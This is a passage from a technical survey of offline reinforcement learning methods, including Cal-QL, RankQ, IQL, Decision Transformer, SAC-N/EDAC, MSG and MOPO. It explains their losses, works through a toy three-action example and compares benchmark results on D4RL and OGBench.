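In a table, C's value can keep falling without harm because the policy avoids C. With a network and continuous actions, pushing an unseen action's value down without limit can distort the critic's values around the data. Choi and Xu (2026), in *RankQ*, plot a critic for a single state with two-dimensional actions after offline training. CQL's values and their slopes were several orders of magnitude larger than those of the other methods. The actor learns by following these slopes, so very steep ones can make its updates unstable.

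The problem is worse for a learner that continues training online. If an action rated at −50 is actually good, the critic needs many updates to correct the estimate. Kim and Oh saw this when they trained with CQL and then switched to ordinary SAC with new data. Performance dropped at the switch, and it dropped more when the weight had been larger.

Calibrated Q-learning, or Cal-QL, which Nakamoto and colleagues published in 2023, puts a floor under the penalty. As Choi and Xu describe it, the push-down term becomes

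average of max( Q(s, a), V_ref(s) ) with a from the learned policy

where V_ref(s) is the value of a reference policy in that state. Once Q(s, a) is below this value, lowering it further no longer reduces the loss, so the push stops.

In the three-action example, if the reference is the behavior policy, which is worth 1.5 in s1, the estimate for C falls from 5 to 1.5 and stays there. With α = 1 and a policy that picks actions in proportion to the exponential of their estimated values, the estimate for A also settles at 1.5 and the estimate for B at about 2.06, so B still has the highest estimate. The estimate for C is still far above its true value of −10. But if C were actually a good drug, an online learner would need to raise its estimate only a little.

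Kim and Oh found that Cal-QL avoided the drop at the start of online training but then improved much more slowly than their own method. Choi and Xu object that Cal-QL, like CQL, prefers logged actions whatever their quality. If 80% of a robot's logged attempts failed, both methods favor the actions that led to failure over untried ones that might be better.

### Ranking actions by their distance from success

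Choi and Xu's RankQ replaces the blanket preference for logged actions with a set of comparisons. It requires a log in which each attempt either succeeded or failed. For an action from a successful attempt, the method creates worse versions by adding a little noise, adding twice that noise, or drawing an action at random. It trains the critic to rank the original first, followed by these versions in that order, and to rank the original above actions taken from unrelated states. For failed attempts, it trains the critic only to rank the logged action above a random one. The loss for each comparison shrinks once the critic has the order right, which limits how far the values can fall.

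An action closer to a successful one is not necessarily better. If two units of a drug succeeded and 2.5 would work even better, the ranking still pushes the estimated value of 2.5 units below that of 2. Choi and Xu acknowledge that the rule can be wrong for individual actions and rely on the Bellman error to correct it, but the Bellman error can do this only where the log has relevant outcomes.

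The RankQ experiments followed offline training with online practice, so the results do not isolate the effect of offline training. On most of the seven D4RL tasks, RankQ was competitive with the best of seven baselines, and it was clearly ahead in the large mazes. CQL and Cal-QL were the only other methods with some success on every task. RankQ's advantage was larger in simulated robot manipulation. A pretrained robot model generated 200 attempts at each of three tasks, and on two of the tasks about 80% of the attempts failed. After further practice, RankQ's average success rate was 38.2 percentage points higher than that of the next best method.

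Choi and Xu also trained a policy on much more simulated data and ran it on a real robot that stacks cubes. Its success rate was 88.9%, compared with 43.1% for the pretrained model before any reinforcement learning. This comparison doesn't show how a policy trained with Cal-QL would have done.

### Following the log for several steps

Kim and Oh keep CQL's penalty and change the Bellman target. Their version, which goes back to a 1994 method called Peng's Q(λ), follows the logged trajectory for several steps instead of one and blends in the critic's value at each step. Working backward from the end of a logged sequence, the target G at step i is

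Gᵢ = rᵢ + γ · [ (1 − λ) · Q(sᵢ₊₁, π) + λ · Gᵢ₊₁ ]

where Q(sᵢ₊₁, π) is the critic's value for the policy's own action. At λ = 0 this is the ordinary target, and as λ approaches 1 it approaches the return that the behavior policy actually got.

Suppose the critic's value for C is still 5 and λ is 0.7. The logged reward in s1 averages 1.5, so the average target for s0 is 0.9 × (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1.5) = 2.30, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary target. Less of the error spreads to earlier states, so a smaller penalty is enough to contain it. The penalty is still necessary because C would otherwise keep the highest value in s1.

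With a fixed log, the values converge to those of a policy that follows β with probability λ and π otherwise. Kim and Oh prove that this mixture does at least as well as the behavior policy, apart from sampling error, and that it can come closer to the best policy than CQL does if the log is good enough. However, the actor that the algorithm trains is π, not the mixture.

Across 15 locomotion datasets, Kim and Oh's method, CPQL, had a total score of 1,252, compared with 1,010 for CQL. EPQ, a successor of CQL that penalizes only states where the log covers too few actions, totaled 1,194. In AntMaze, CPQL totaled 398 and CQL 304. CPQL's scores also varied less with α than CQL's. On the hammer and ball-moving tasks, both methods scored near zero. Kim and Oh warn that following the log for several steps may hurt performance when the logged behavior is poor. Setting λ to 0 then restores the ordinary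 target.

### More pessimism where outcomes are rare

When a critic predicts a distribution of returns, as QR-DQN's does, pessimism has to lower that distribution rather than a single value. CODAC, an offline method with such a critic, lowers every quantile by the same amount for a given state and action. Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a uniform penalty is too crude because logged data provide much more information about typical outcomes than about extreme ones.

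They show that the error in an estimated quantile is, with high probability, at most about

(1/f) · √( ln(2|S||A|/δ) / (2N) )

N is the number of logged examples of the action in that state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The new term is f, the density of returns around that quantile. If the density is ten times lower around the worst 1% of outcomes than around the middle, the error bound is ten times larger there. A penalty large enough for the extremes is then larger than necessary in the middle.

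Nobody knows f in practice, so Iwaki and Osogami train ten predictors and lower each quantile in proportion to how much the ten predictions of it differ. They report better results than CODAC on a simulated inventory-management task with a mix of expert and random data. One task is weak evidence, and they had tuned both methods on it.

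## Learning values without evaluating unseen actions

CQL lets the critic rate unseen actions and then pushes those ratings down. Another family of methods keeps them out of training altogether. A Bellman target needs a next action a′, and a log of whole episodes already contains one, namely the action that somebody took next. The target becomes

r + γ · Q(s′, a′), with a′ from the log

This is an old update called SARSA, after the state, action, reward, next state and next action it uses. It estimates the value of the behavior policy. In the three-action example, half the logged visits to s1 continue with A and half with B, so the average target for s0 is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which is the behavior policy's expected return from s0. The critic may still give C a value of 5, but no target uses that value.

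### Improving the policy once

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, turned this into a complete method. They train a critic for the behavior policy until it converges, improve the policy once against that critic, and stop. The improvement step still needs a constraint, because a policy free to maximize the critic would pick C. They tried three constraints: picking the best of several actions sampled from a model of the log, penalizing KL(π‖β), and imitating the log with more weight on better actions. All three usually beat the best published D4RL results of algorithms that keep alternating between updating the critic and the policy.

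Published scores come from different implementations, so they also ran the KL version in three ways using one code base. The "several steps" version retrains the critic and policy to convergence in each round, and the "alternating" version updates each a little at a time, as most actor-critic methods do.

| Dataset | One step | Several steps | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
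| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |

One explanation is that each further step needs a critic for a policy that differs more from the log, so less of the data is relevant. Another is that every step reuses the same data. If the log makes an action look better than it is, the first improved policy favors that action, and the next critic, trained on the same log, repeats the error and passes it back to earlier states. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this iterative error exploitation. They illustrate it in a grid world where one state always gives a reward of 1 and many others give noisy rewards averaging −0.5. In a log of 100 episodes, a few of the bad states look good by chance. In the run they show, the policy was best after one step, and later policies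 moved toward the overrated states.

On a robot task, fresh critics trained on separate data from the same behavior policy did not share the original critics' overestimates, which supports the explanation that reusing the data causes them. But the fresh critics' squared error still grew as the policy moved away from the logged data, so data reuse is only part of the problem.

The extra steps helped on HalfCheetah with random data, which cover many actions but contain few good ones. When random and medium episodes were mixed, the one-step method pulled ahead with surprisingly few medium episodes. In *You Only Evaluate Once*, Goo and Niekum (2021) proposed a method with a single evaluation as a baseline that repeated improvement ought to beat, and they also found it competitive on part of D4RL.

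One step of policy improvement fails when a good result depends on several improved decisions in a row. Suppose a state y comes before s0 and has two logged actions. One ends the episode with a reward of 1.4, and the other gives no reward and leads to s0. Continuing to s0 and then choosing B in s1 is worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, which is better than stopping. The behavior policy's critic values continuing at only 0.9 × 1.35 = 1.22, because half the logged visits to s1 ended with A. The one-step policy therefore ends the episode in y, even though it would have picked B in s1. Repeating the improvement step would fix this, but it would require evaluating a policy other than the behavior policy.

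### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found a way to repeat the improvement while still using only logged actions. Their method, IQL, replaces the average value of the logged actions in a state with an estimate close to the highest one. It gets this estimate from expectile regression, which is ordinary squared-error fitting with unequal weights. For a gap u between a data point and the estimate, the loss is

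L(u) = τ · u² if u is positive, and (1 − τ) · u² if u is negative

With τ = 0.5, the best estimate is the average. With τ = 0.9, a data point above the estimate counts nine times as much as one below it, so the estimate moves up toward the highest values.

IQL trains two functions in turn. The first, V(s), estimates the value of a state:

loss for V = average over logged (s, a) of L( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

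The second is the critic, which uses V in its target:

loss for Q = average over logged (s, a, r, s′) of ( r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s, a) )²

Neither loss uses actions from the policy. To limit chance overestimates, IQL trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates when it fits V.

In s1, the critic learns values of 1 for A and 2 for B. At τ = 0.9, the best V satisfies 0.9 · (2 − V) = 0.1 · (V − 1), so V(s1) = 1.9, and the target for s0 is 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71. The value of continuing from y follows from this target.

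| τ | V(s1) | Target for s0 | Going on from y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| 0.7 | 1.70 | 1.53 | 1.38 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 1.71 | 1.54 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.61 |
| Best logged actions | 2 | 1.80 | 1.62 |

Ending the episode in y gives a reward of 1.4, so IQL makes the right choice there with τ = 0.9 but not with τ = 0.7. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V never decreases as τ rises, never exceeds the best value attainable with actions in the support, and approaches that value as τ nears 1. This limit is the restricted maximum used in BCQ, so raising τ alone moves IQL from SARSA to Q-learning on the logged actions.

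The estimate also depends on how often the log contains the good action. At τ = 0.9, V(s1) is 1.5 if B makes up 10% of the log and 1.08 if B makes up 1%. CQL with α = 1 ranked B below A in the 10% case. IQL's critic keeps the correct values of 1 for A and 2 for B, and the rarity of B only lowers the value of s1 used in the targets for earlier states.

A very high τ would correct for this, but it makes training harder because V then depends on the few highest estimates, including any overestimates. Researchers choose τ by task; Kostrikov and colleagues, for example, used 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for AntMaze. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a high τ cut IQL's total return by 16.2%, about as much as leaving out reward normalization did (17.2%).

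### Getting a policy out of the values

After this training, IQL has values but no policy. It gets one by advantage-weighted imitation, which copies the logged actions but gives better ones more weight:

maximize the average over logged (s, a) of exp( k · (Q(s, a) − V(s)) ) · ln π(a|s)

The difference Q − V is the action's advantage, and k sets how strongly the weights favor good actions. With k = 0, the method is plain cloning. At s1 with τ = 0.9, A has an advantage of −0.9 and B of 0.1. With k = 3, B's weight is about 20 times A's, and the policy picks B 95% of the time, compared with 62% when k = 0.5. Weights above 100 count as 100, so that a few actions can't dominate.

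*Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) explains that the same policy solves a constrained problem. The policy π that maximizes the average advantage minus (1/k) · KL(π‖β) is proportional to β(a|s) · exp(k · advantage). An action with zero probability under β, such as C, therefore has zero probability under π. IQL thus constrains its policy, but it does not use the constraint when estimating values.

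This holds for a policy that can take any shape, but IQL's policy network outputs a single bell curve. If A and B are doses of one and two units and k is 0.5, the curve centers on 1.62 units, a dose that isn't in the log. The final policy can therefore choose unseen actions even when value learning avoids them.

A riskier way to get a policy is to use a loss like that of TD3+BC, which *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) lists as an alternative for IQL. With this loss, the 5 for C can influence the policy again, and only the imitation term limits its effect. How much the extraction method affects the final score is a separate question from how to learn the values.

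### Why IQL needs two functions

The expectile loss is used to fit a separate V, rather than applied directly to the critic with the target r + γ · Q(s′, a′), because that target varies with both the next action in the data and the randomness of the environment. A high expectile over both would treat a lucky outcome as if it resulted from the choice of action.

The action D from the earlier discussion of BCQ gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and −10 otherwise, so its true value is −8. If the log contains thousands of samples of D, applying an expectile of 0.9 directly to the critic gives D a value of 0, and an expectile of 0.99 gives it 8.3, well above B's 2. IQL averages over the outcomes of D when it fits Q, which gives −8, and applies the expectile only when it compares actions.

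IQL's averaging needs enough data. IQL has no penalty for actions with few samples in the log, so a single lucky sample of D misleads it, as it does BCQ.

### Asking for a high return

Some methods drop value functions entirely. They train a network to predict the logged action from the state and the return that the episode went on to achieve, then give it a high return as input when they run the policy. Researchers call this return-conditioned supervised learning. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, which reads the past states, actions and desired returns as a sequence. The paper reported results as good as or better than the best value-based offline methods of the time on Atari games and simulated robots. *RvS* (2021) conditions on either a goal or the average future reward per step. CHAI's *RvS* (2025),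 a research center's news post on that work, reports that a plain two-layer network was competitive with much more complex methods but had weak results on random data.

With unlimited data, the policy is the behavior policy with new weights:

π(a|s, R) = β(a|s) · P(R|s, a) / P(R|s)

P(R|s, a) is the probability that the logged behavior reaches a return of R after taking a in s. In s1, conditioning on a return of 2 gives B every time. Conditioning on a return of 5 is undefined because no logged episode returned 5, but a network will still produce an output. The extrapolation problem is now with unseen returns instead of unseen actions.

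When outcomes are random, conditioning on return confuses luck with skill, as the one-function version of IQL does. If the log contains A, B and D, only D ever returned 10, so asking for 10 produces D every time, for an average return of −8. Asking for a lower return does not always help. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, construct a case in which one action is likely to return 1 but is rare in the log, while the other is unlikely to return 1 but is common. Suppose the good action makes up 10% of the log and succeeds 90% of the time, and the other makes up 90% and succeeds 10% of the time. Half of the successful episodes then come from each action, so asking for 1 yields an even mix that averages 0.5, while a critic would learn values of 0.9 and 0.1 and always pick the good action.

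They also bound the shortfall of the best such policy from the optimal one:

shortfall ≤ ε · (1/f + 3) · H²

H is the number of steps, ε is the largest probability that an action has an unusual outcome, and f is the share of logged episodes with the requested return. In a deterministic environment, ε is 0, and the method finds the best policy if the best return occurs in the log and the user asks for it. But with ε = 0.01, f = 0.1 and H = 10, the bound is 13, which is more than the largest possible return of 10.

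The log may not contain the best return. Suppose that every logged episode that reached s1 through y ended with A, and that B was taken only in episodes that started in s0. From y, the log then contains returns of 1.4 and 0.81 but never 1.62, so no requested return leads reliably to the best route. IQL avoids this problem because it estimates V(s1) from every logged visit to s1. The best return is even less likely to appear in the log when the task is long. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic problem with H steps in which learning the right first action takes on the order of 10^(H/2) episodes, or ten billion for 20 steps.

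### Results on D4RL and OGBench

Kostrikov and colleagues compared these methods on D4RL. The table adds up normalized scores over nine locomotion datasets and six mazes.

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 466.7 | 100.2 |
| Cloning the best 10% of episodes | 666.2 | 134.2 |
| Decision Transformer | 672.6 | 112.2 |
| One-step, weighted imitation | 684.6 | 125.3 |
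| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 163.8 |
| CQL | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 |

In locomotion, copying the best tenth of the episodes does nearly as well as any other method, so these tasks barely test whether a method can combine episodes. The medium and large mazes test this better because their datasets contain few or no near-optimal routes. On the two large-maze datasets, IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5, while the one-step method and Decision Transformer scored 0 on both. IQL also trained in about 20 minutes, compared with 80 for CQL.

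Return conditioning did better when the data were scarce but high-quality. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that Decision Transformer beat IQL on the pen task with only 25 human demonstrations, possibly because it uses the history as well as the current state. With 5,000 expert episodes of the same task, the value-based methods matched it.

Results for plain IQL are less favorable in OGBench, where Park and colleagues adapted several methods to goal-reaching. CRL, the one-step method in their comparison, learns how likely the behavior policy is to reach each goal. HIQL uses expectile regression to train one value function, then derives from it a policy for choosing subgoals and another for reaching them. The table gives success rates in percent.

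| Task | Cloning | CRL | IQL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze, long routes | 24 | 83 | 34 | 91 |
| Ant, large maze, short fragments | 3 | 11 | 7 | 67 |
| Ant, large maze with teleporters | 26 | 53 | 35 | 42 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 6 | 19 | 68 | 15 |
| Robot arm, nine-button puzzle | 2 | 3 | 95 | 12 |
| Robot arm, three cubes | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

As expected, the one-step method collapsed when the log contained only fragments of trajectories. Plain IQL did no better, although in principle it should be able to join fragments. HIQL could join them, but its split into subgoals may have helped as much as its value function.

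The teleporters send the robot to a random exit, and one of the three exits is a dead end. HIQL has no separate critic to average over these random outcomes, and its success rate fell from 91% to 42% with teleporters. Park and colleagues attribute the drop to overestimating values because of lucky outcomes. This can't be the whole explanation, because a simpler method with the same kind of value function succeeded 45% of the time at moving a point through a large maze, with or without teleporters.

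In 2025 and 2026, researchers still use IQL, though more as a component and a baseline than as the leading method. Choi and colleagues chose its critic because its value targets do not depend on the policy, which let them vary policy training without changing value learning. They updated the policy in several successive steps, keeping each new policy close to the previous one. With weighted imitation as the first step, the additional steps helped on Hopper's medium-replay data, but on expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, returns collapsed with longer chains at a setting where a single step kept a high return. They did not rank IQL against newer algorithms. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), which proposes a flow policy, presents IQL's losses as background and gives 0.7 as the typical τ.

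Work on return conditioning also continues. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the reweighting formula to several returns, so a user can request a value for each objective. *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes successors to Decision Transformer that add example demonstrations as prompts, or that can condition on future states and other features of an episode as well as on returns. These changes let the user make a wider range of requests, but the policy's actions are still a guess when no logged episode matches the request.

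The evidence for IQL as a complete algorithm is mixed. It beat CQL most clearly in D4RL's mazes in 2021. On OGBench in 2024, it was the best of the six methods on several robot-arm tasks, but it scored 0 in the giant mazes and on the four-cube task.

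## Uncertainty penalties on critics and on learned models of the environment

Policy constraints, Conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning all steer the policy away from actions missing from the log, even though some of those actions are easy to evaluate. If doses of one and two units give consistent results, a dose of 1.5 units is much less risky than a dose of five. Another family of methods estimates the uncertainty of each value and lowers the more uncertain values by more.

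### Critics that disagree

Methods usually estimate reliability with an ensemble, a set of networks with the same design trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Training pushes the networks toward the same values where data are dense, but where data are sparse, their outputs depend largely on their starting weights and tend to differ.

Suppose five critics all rate A at about 1 and B at about 2, but rate C at 8, 5, 4, 1 and −3. A policy that follows the mean still picks C, whose mean is 3, but one that follows the minimum picks B, because C's minimum is −3. Another option is a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. C's standard deviation is 3.7, so subtracting it once gives −0.7, and B again has the highest value.

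Online learners often add the standard deviation to the mean to encourage exploration. An offline learner cannot try the action, so it subtracts the standard deviation as a penalty.

Exploration methods add a novelty score to the reward, and offline methods can subtract any such score instead. Rezaeifar and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name "anti-exploration", and in 2023 Nikulin and colleagues built a method that uses random network distillation to compute the score. In random network distillation, one network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second, fixed network with random weights. It does this well on inputs like those in its training data and badly elsewhere, so its error serves as a novelty score. A novelty score takes less computation than an ensemble of critics, but it measures distance from the data rather than uncertainty about the value, so it penalizes an unfamiliar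 action even when its result is easy to predict.

The critics in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong value, as straight-line critics do for C. The penalty works only if the networks can fit the logged data in different ways and still differ after training.

### SAC-N and EDAC

Many actor-critic algorithms already train two critics and use the lower estimate. An, Moon and colleagues (2021) tested larger numbers of critics in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*. Their method, SAC-N, is the standard SAC algorithm with N critics instead of two. It uses the lowest of the N estimates in the Bellman target and trains the actor to maximize the lowest estimate. SAC-N needs no model of the behavior policy and, unlike CQL, does not have to sample unseen actions to lower their values.

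If the N estimates for an action behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest one averages about

m − k(N) · σ

where k(N) is about 0.6 for two critics, 1.6 for ten, 2.3 for fifty and 3.0 for 500. Taking the minimum therefore resembles subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, and N sets the multiple. The multiple grows slowly, so going from ten critics to 500 only about doubles the penalty.

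An and colleagues checked this on HalfCheetah's medium data with ten critics. Throughout training, the estimates varied more for random actions than for actions from the behavior policy, and taking the minimum lowered the values of random actions by much more. This difference in penalties grew with N.

On Hopper, SAC-N needed 200 to 500 critics, although five or fewer were enough on the medium-replay data. An and colleagues traced this need to the critics' slopes. All the critics have the same value at a logged action, so they can differ just beside it only if their slopes differ. Suppose two critics both give the two-unit dose a value of 2. If both slope upward by 1 per unit, both give a dose of 2.5 units a value of 2.5, so the larger dose has the higher minimum. If one slopes upward and the other downward, their values for the larger dose are 2.5 and 1.5, so the two-unit dose has the higher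 minimum.

They also prove a bound on the spread. Scale each critic's gradient with respect to the action to length 1, and let 1 − ε be the lowest cosine similarity between any two of these gradients. Then there is a direction in which an action can move by a distance k while the variance of the critics' estimates stays at or below

(1/d) · ((N − 1)/N) · k² · ε

where d is the number of action dimensions. For Hopper's three torques, ten critics, ε = 0.1 and a move of 0.5, the variance is at most 0.0075, a standard deviation of 0.09. Over the same distance, a single critic's value can change by 0.5. The penalty in that direction is then too weak to hold the policy back.

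Their second algorithm, EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic), adds a term to the loss that lowers the average cosine similarity between the critics' gradients at logged actions. With this term, fewer than 50 critics were enough on Hopper. The table gives normalized scores for the two algorithms and for An and colleagues' own rerun of CQL.

| Dataset | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 31.3 | 28.0 | 28.4 |
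| HalfCheetah, medium | 46.9 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 61.9 | 100.3 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 76.8 | 78.7 | 87.1 |
| Average of 18 locomotion datasets | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
| Pen, human | 35.2 | 9.5 | 52.1 |
| Pen, cloned | 27.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |

SAC with its usual two critics averaged 16.2 on the locomotion datasets, so the extra critics account for nearly all of SAC-N's score. Both methods also chose actions further from the logged ones than CQL did. On the human pen data, which contain only 5,000 transitions, SAC-N did worse than plain cloning, which scored 25.8. Both methods scored below 1 on every hammer and ball-moving task.

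Training with 500 critics took only about twice as long as plain SAC, because the networks are small and run in parallel. A thousand updates took 44 seconds with 500 critics, 38 with CQL, 31 with EDAC and 21 with plain SAC. Memory use rose from 1.3 to 5.1 gigabytes with 500 critics. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the large ensemble that SAC-N often needs as its weakness.

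Another way to use fewer critics is to keep two and change the action at which they compute the target. In their 2026 work on pessimistic auxiliary policies, Zhang and colleagues subtract half the gap between two critics from their mean, which gives the lower of the two estimates. They then move the policy's action a small step in the direction that raises this lower estimate. Suppose the policy would give a dose of three units, the critics estimate its value at 3 and 1, and the lower estimate rises as the dose gets smaller. The target then uses a slightly smaller dose. The step shrinks to zero during training. Zhang and colleagues report that this improved results on D4RL for TD3+BC and a diffusion-policy method, both of which also constrain the policy.

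### Shared and independent targets

SAC-N and EDAC train every critic on the same target, which uses the minimum of the critics' estimates. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) argue that sharing this target can make the value estimates optimistic instead of pessimistic.

In the drug example, suppose that A no longer ends the episode but leads to a state that the critics value differently, so that their estimates of A have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A shared target that subtracts the standard deviation trains every critic to rate A at 0. B stays at 2, so a straight line through the two points now gives C a value of 8, up from 5. All the critics agree on 8, so the standard deviation at C is 0 and so is the penalty.

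If each critic instead learns from its own estimate, the critics' lines all pass through 2 for B but have different slopes. On a straight line, the value at five units is four times B's value minus three times A's, so the estimates of C average 5 with a standard deviation of 3. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 2, and subtracting two gives −1.

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general version for infinitely wide networks. With independent targets, each critic's errors propagate through the Bellman updates before the algorithm measures their spread. The spread cannot be negative, so subtracting it never raises the value. With shared targets, the algorithm measures the spread first and then propagates it with weights that can be negative, like the −3 on A in the example. Of 1,000 simulations with linear critics and random data, 221 produced a bonus instead of a penalty for at least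 one state-action pair.

The MSG algorithm gives each critic its own target, r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′), and trains the actor on the mean of the critics minus four or eight standard deviations. It can also add a term like CQL's to the critics' loss. The table compares MSG's AntMaze scores with the published scores of implicit Q-learning (IQL).

| Maze and data | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
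| Medium, "play" | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets, which differed from MSG by two lines of code, failed completely in these mazes, whether they had four critics or 64. This is strong evidence for the argument. The comparison with IQL is weaker evidence, because Ghasemipour and colleagues tried eight combinations of settings for each maze and reported the best, while IQL's published scores come from one setting for all the mazes.

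The locomotion results are harder to reconcile. With shared minimum targets, Ghasemipour and colleagues found no loss in score with four critics, but a significant drop on seven of twelve datasets with 64. An and colleagues used the same kind of target and got some of the best scores of the time on these tasks, with ensembles ranging from five or fewer critics on some datasets to as many as 500 on others. The results may disagree partly because 64 critics are too many for some datasets.

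Even with independent critics, MSG needed the CQL-like term on logs that contain only expert behavior. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute this to the lack of bad actions in such logs, which leaves the ensemble no basis for predicting what those actions do. Training with 64 separate critics also ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one. Ensembles whose critics share most of their layers ran almost as fast as a single critic but failed in the mazes with most settings.

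### Practicing in a learned model

A model-based method first uses the logged data to train a network that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. The policy then trains on episodes simulated by this learned model, without the expense or risk of acting in the real environment.

A learned model of the environment permits actions that the log does not contain, because it returns a prediction for any action in any state. This prediction includes the next state, so a policy can learn to get back to familiar states after an unfamiliar step. The model learns from every transition by ordinary prediction, without bootstrapping, even in tasks like AntMaze where almost every reward is 0. One can also reuse the model for a new task by changing the reward function.

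MBPO, a 2019 model-based algorithm for online reinforcement learning, became the starting point for several offline methods. It runs the policy in a learned model for a few steps from logged states, adds the results to the training data and updates the policy with SAC. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tests MBPO unmodified on D4RL. On the medium-replay data, MBPO scored 47.3 on HalfCheetah and 49.8 on Hopper, compared with −2.4 and 1.9 for SAC alone.

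But the policy now maximizes return in the model, so it learns to choose actions for which the model's predictions are too favorable. If the model predicts a reward of 5 for C, the policy picks C in every imagined episode and collects a high return each time. More imagined episodes do not help, because they all come from the same model. The same selection effect makes a critic's overestimates harmful, but with a model, wrong predictions of the next state can also cause harm.

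### MOPO's lower bound

Yu and colleagues designed MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) around a bound on this damage. Write η(π) for the true average return of a policy and η̂(π) for its return in the model. To compare them, imagine running the policy in the model for the first j steps and in the real environment from then on, and call the average return W_j. W₀ is then the true return, and W_j approaches the model's return as j grows. The difference between the two is a sum of small changes:

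η̂(π) − η(π) = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + …

W_{j+1} and W_j differ in one transition only, the one after step j, which comes from the model in the first and from the real environment in the second. Everything before it is the same, and everything after it has the true value V^π. The change is therefore γ^{j+1} times the average of

G(s, a) = average V^π(s′) with s′ from the model − average V^π(s′) with s′ from reality

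over the states and actions that the policy visits at step j in the model. Adding up the changes gives the telescoping lemma:

η̂(π) − η(π) = Σⱼ γ^{j+1} · E[ G(sⱼ, aⱼ) ]

The lemma assumes a known reward function. If the model must predict rewards too, errors in those predictions also affect the estimated return. In the three-action example, a model that predicts a reward of 5 for C inflates the estimated return from s0 by 13.5, as much as a critic that assigns C a value of 5.

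Nobody can compute G, because it depends on the true values. But if every reward is at most r_max in absolute value, every value is at most c = r_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so |G(s, a)| is at most c · d(s, a). Here d(s, a) is the largest possible difference between a function's average over the predicted next states and its average over the real ones, among functions with values between −1 and 1. It is 0 if the model is exactly right and 2 if the predicted and real next states have no overlap.

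Yu and colleagues call a function u an admissible error estimator if u(s, a) is at least d(s, a) for every state and action. Given such a u, they change the reward in the model to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a), with λ = γ · c

The penalty at each step is then at least the maximum amount by which the model's error at that step could inflate the return. So the penalized return in the model, η̃(π), is never higher than the true return, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize it safely.

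The policy π̂ that maximizes it comes with a guarantee. For every policy π,

η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λ · ε_u(π)

where ε_u(π) is the discounted sum of u along the path that π takes in the model. The true return of π̂ is at least its penalized return, which is at least the penalized return of π, because π̂ maximizes that quantity. The penalized return of π is its return in the model minus λ · ε_u(π), and its return in the model can itself be below the true return by up to λ · ε_u(π). These two subtractions give the factor of 2.

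If π is the behavior policy, ε_u should be small, because the model learned from that policy's data. The learned policy should therefore perform at least about as well as the behavior policy. It can perform much better if a better policy also stays where the model is accurate, even if that policy takes actions missing from the data.

### The error estimate in practice

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 5 for C with u = 4, and a reward of 2 for B with u = 0. With λ = 1, C's penalized reward is 1, so the policy picks B. With λ = 0.5, C's penalized reward is 3, so the policy picks C and gets −10. The policy chooses correctly with λ = 1 even though the bound does not hold, since C's penalized reward of 1 is far above its true reward of −10. To be admissible, u would have to be at least 15 for C. MOPO can work without its guarantee as long as the penalty ranks the actions correctly.

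The theorem requires u to be large enough at every state and action, including those the log does not cover, which cannot be checked from the log. The MOPO algorithm therefore uses a heuristic for u. It trains an ensemble of models, each of which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and reward, and sets u to the largest predicted standard deviation in the ensemble. Yu and colleagues state that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee, and they let the user choose λ instead of using the theoretical value.

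*Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) compares this choice with the largest distance between any two models' mean predictions and with the standard deviation of the whole ensemble, which combines the spread of the means with the noise each model predicts.

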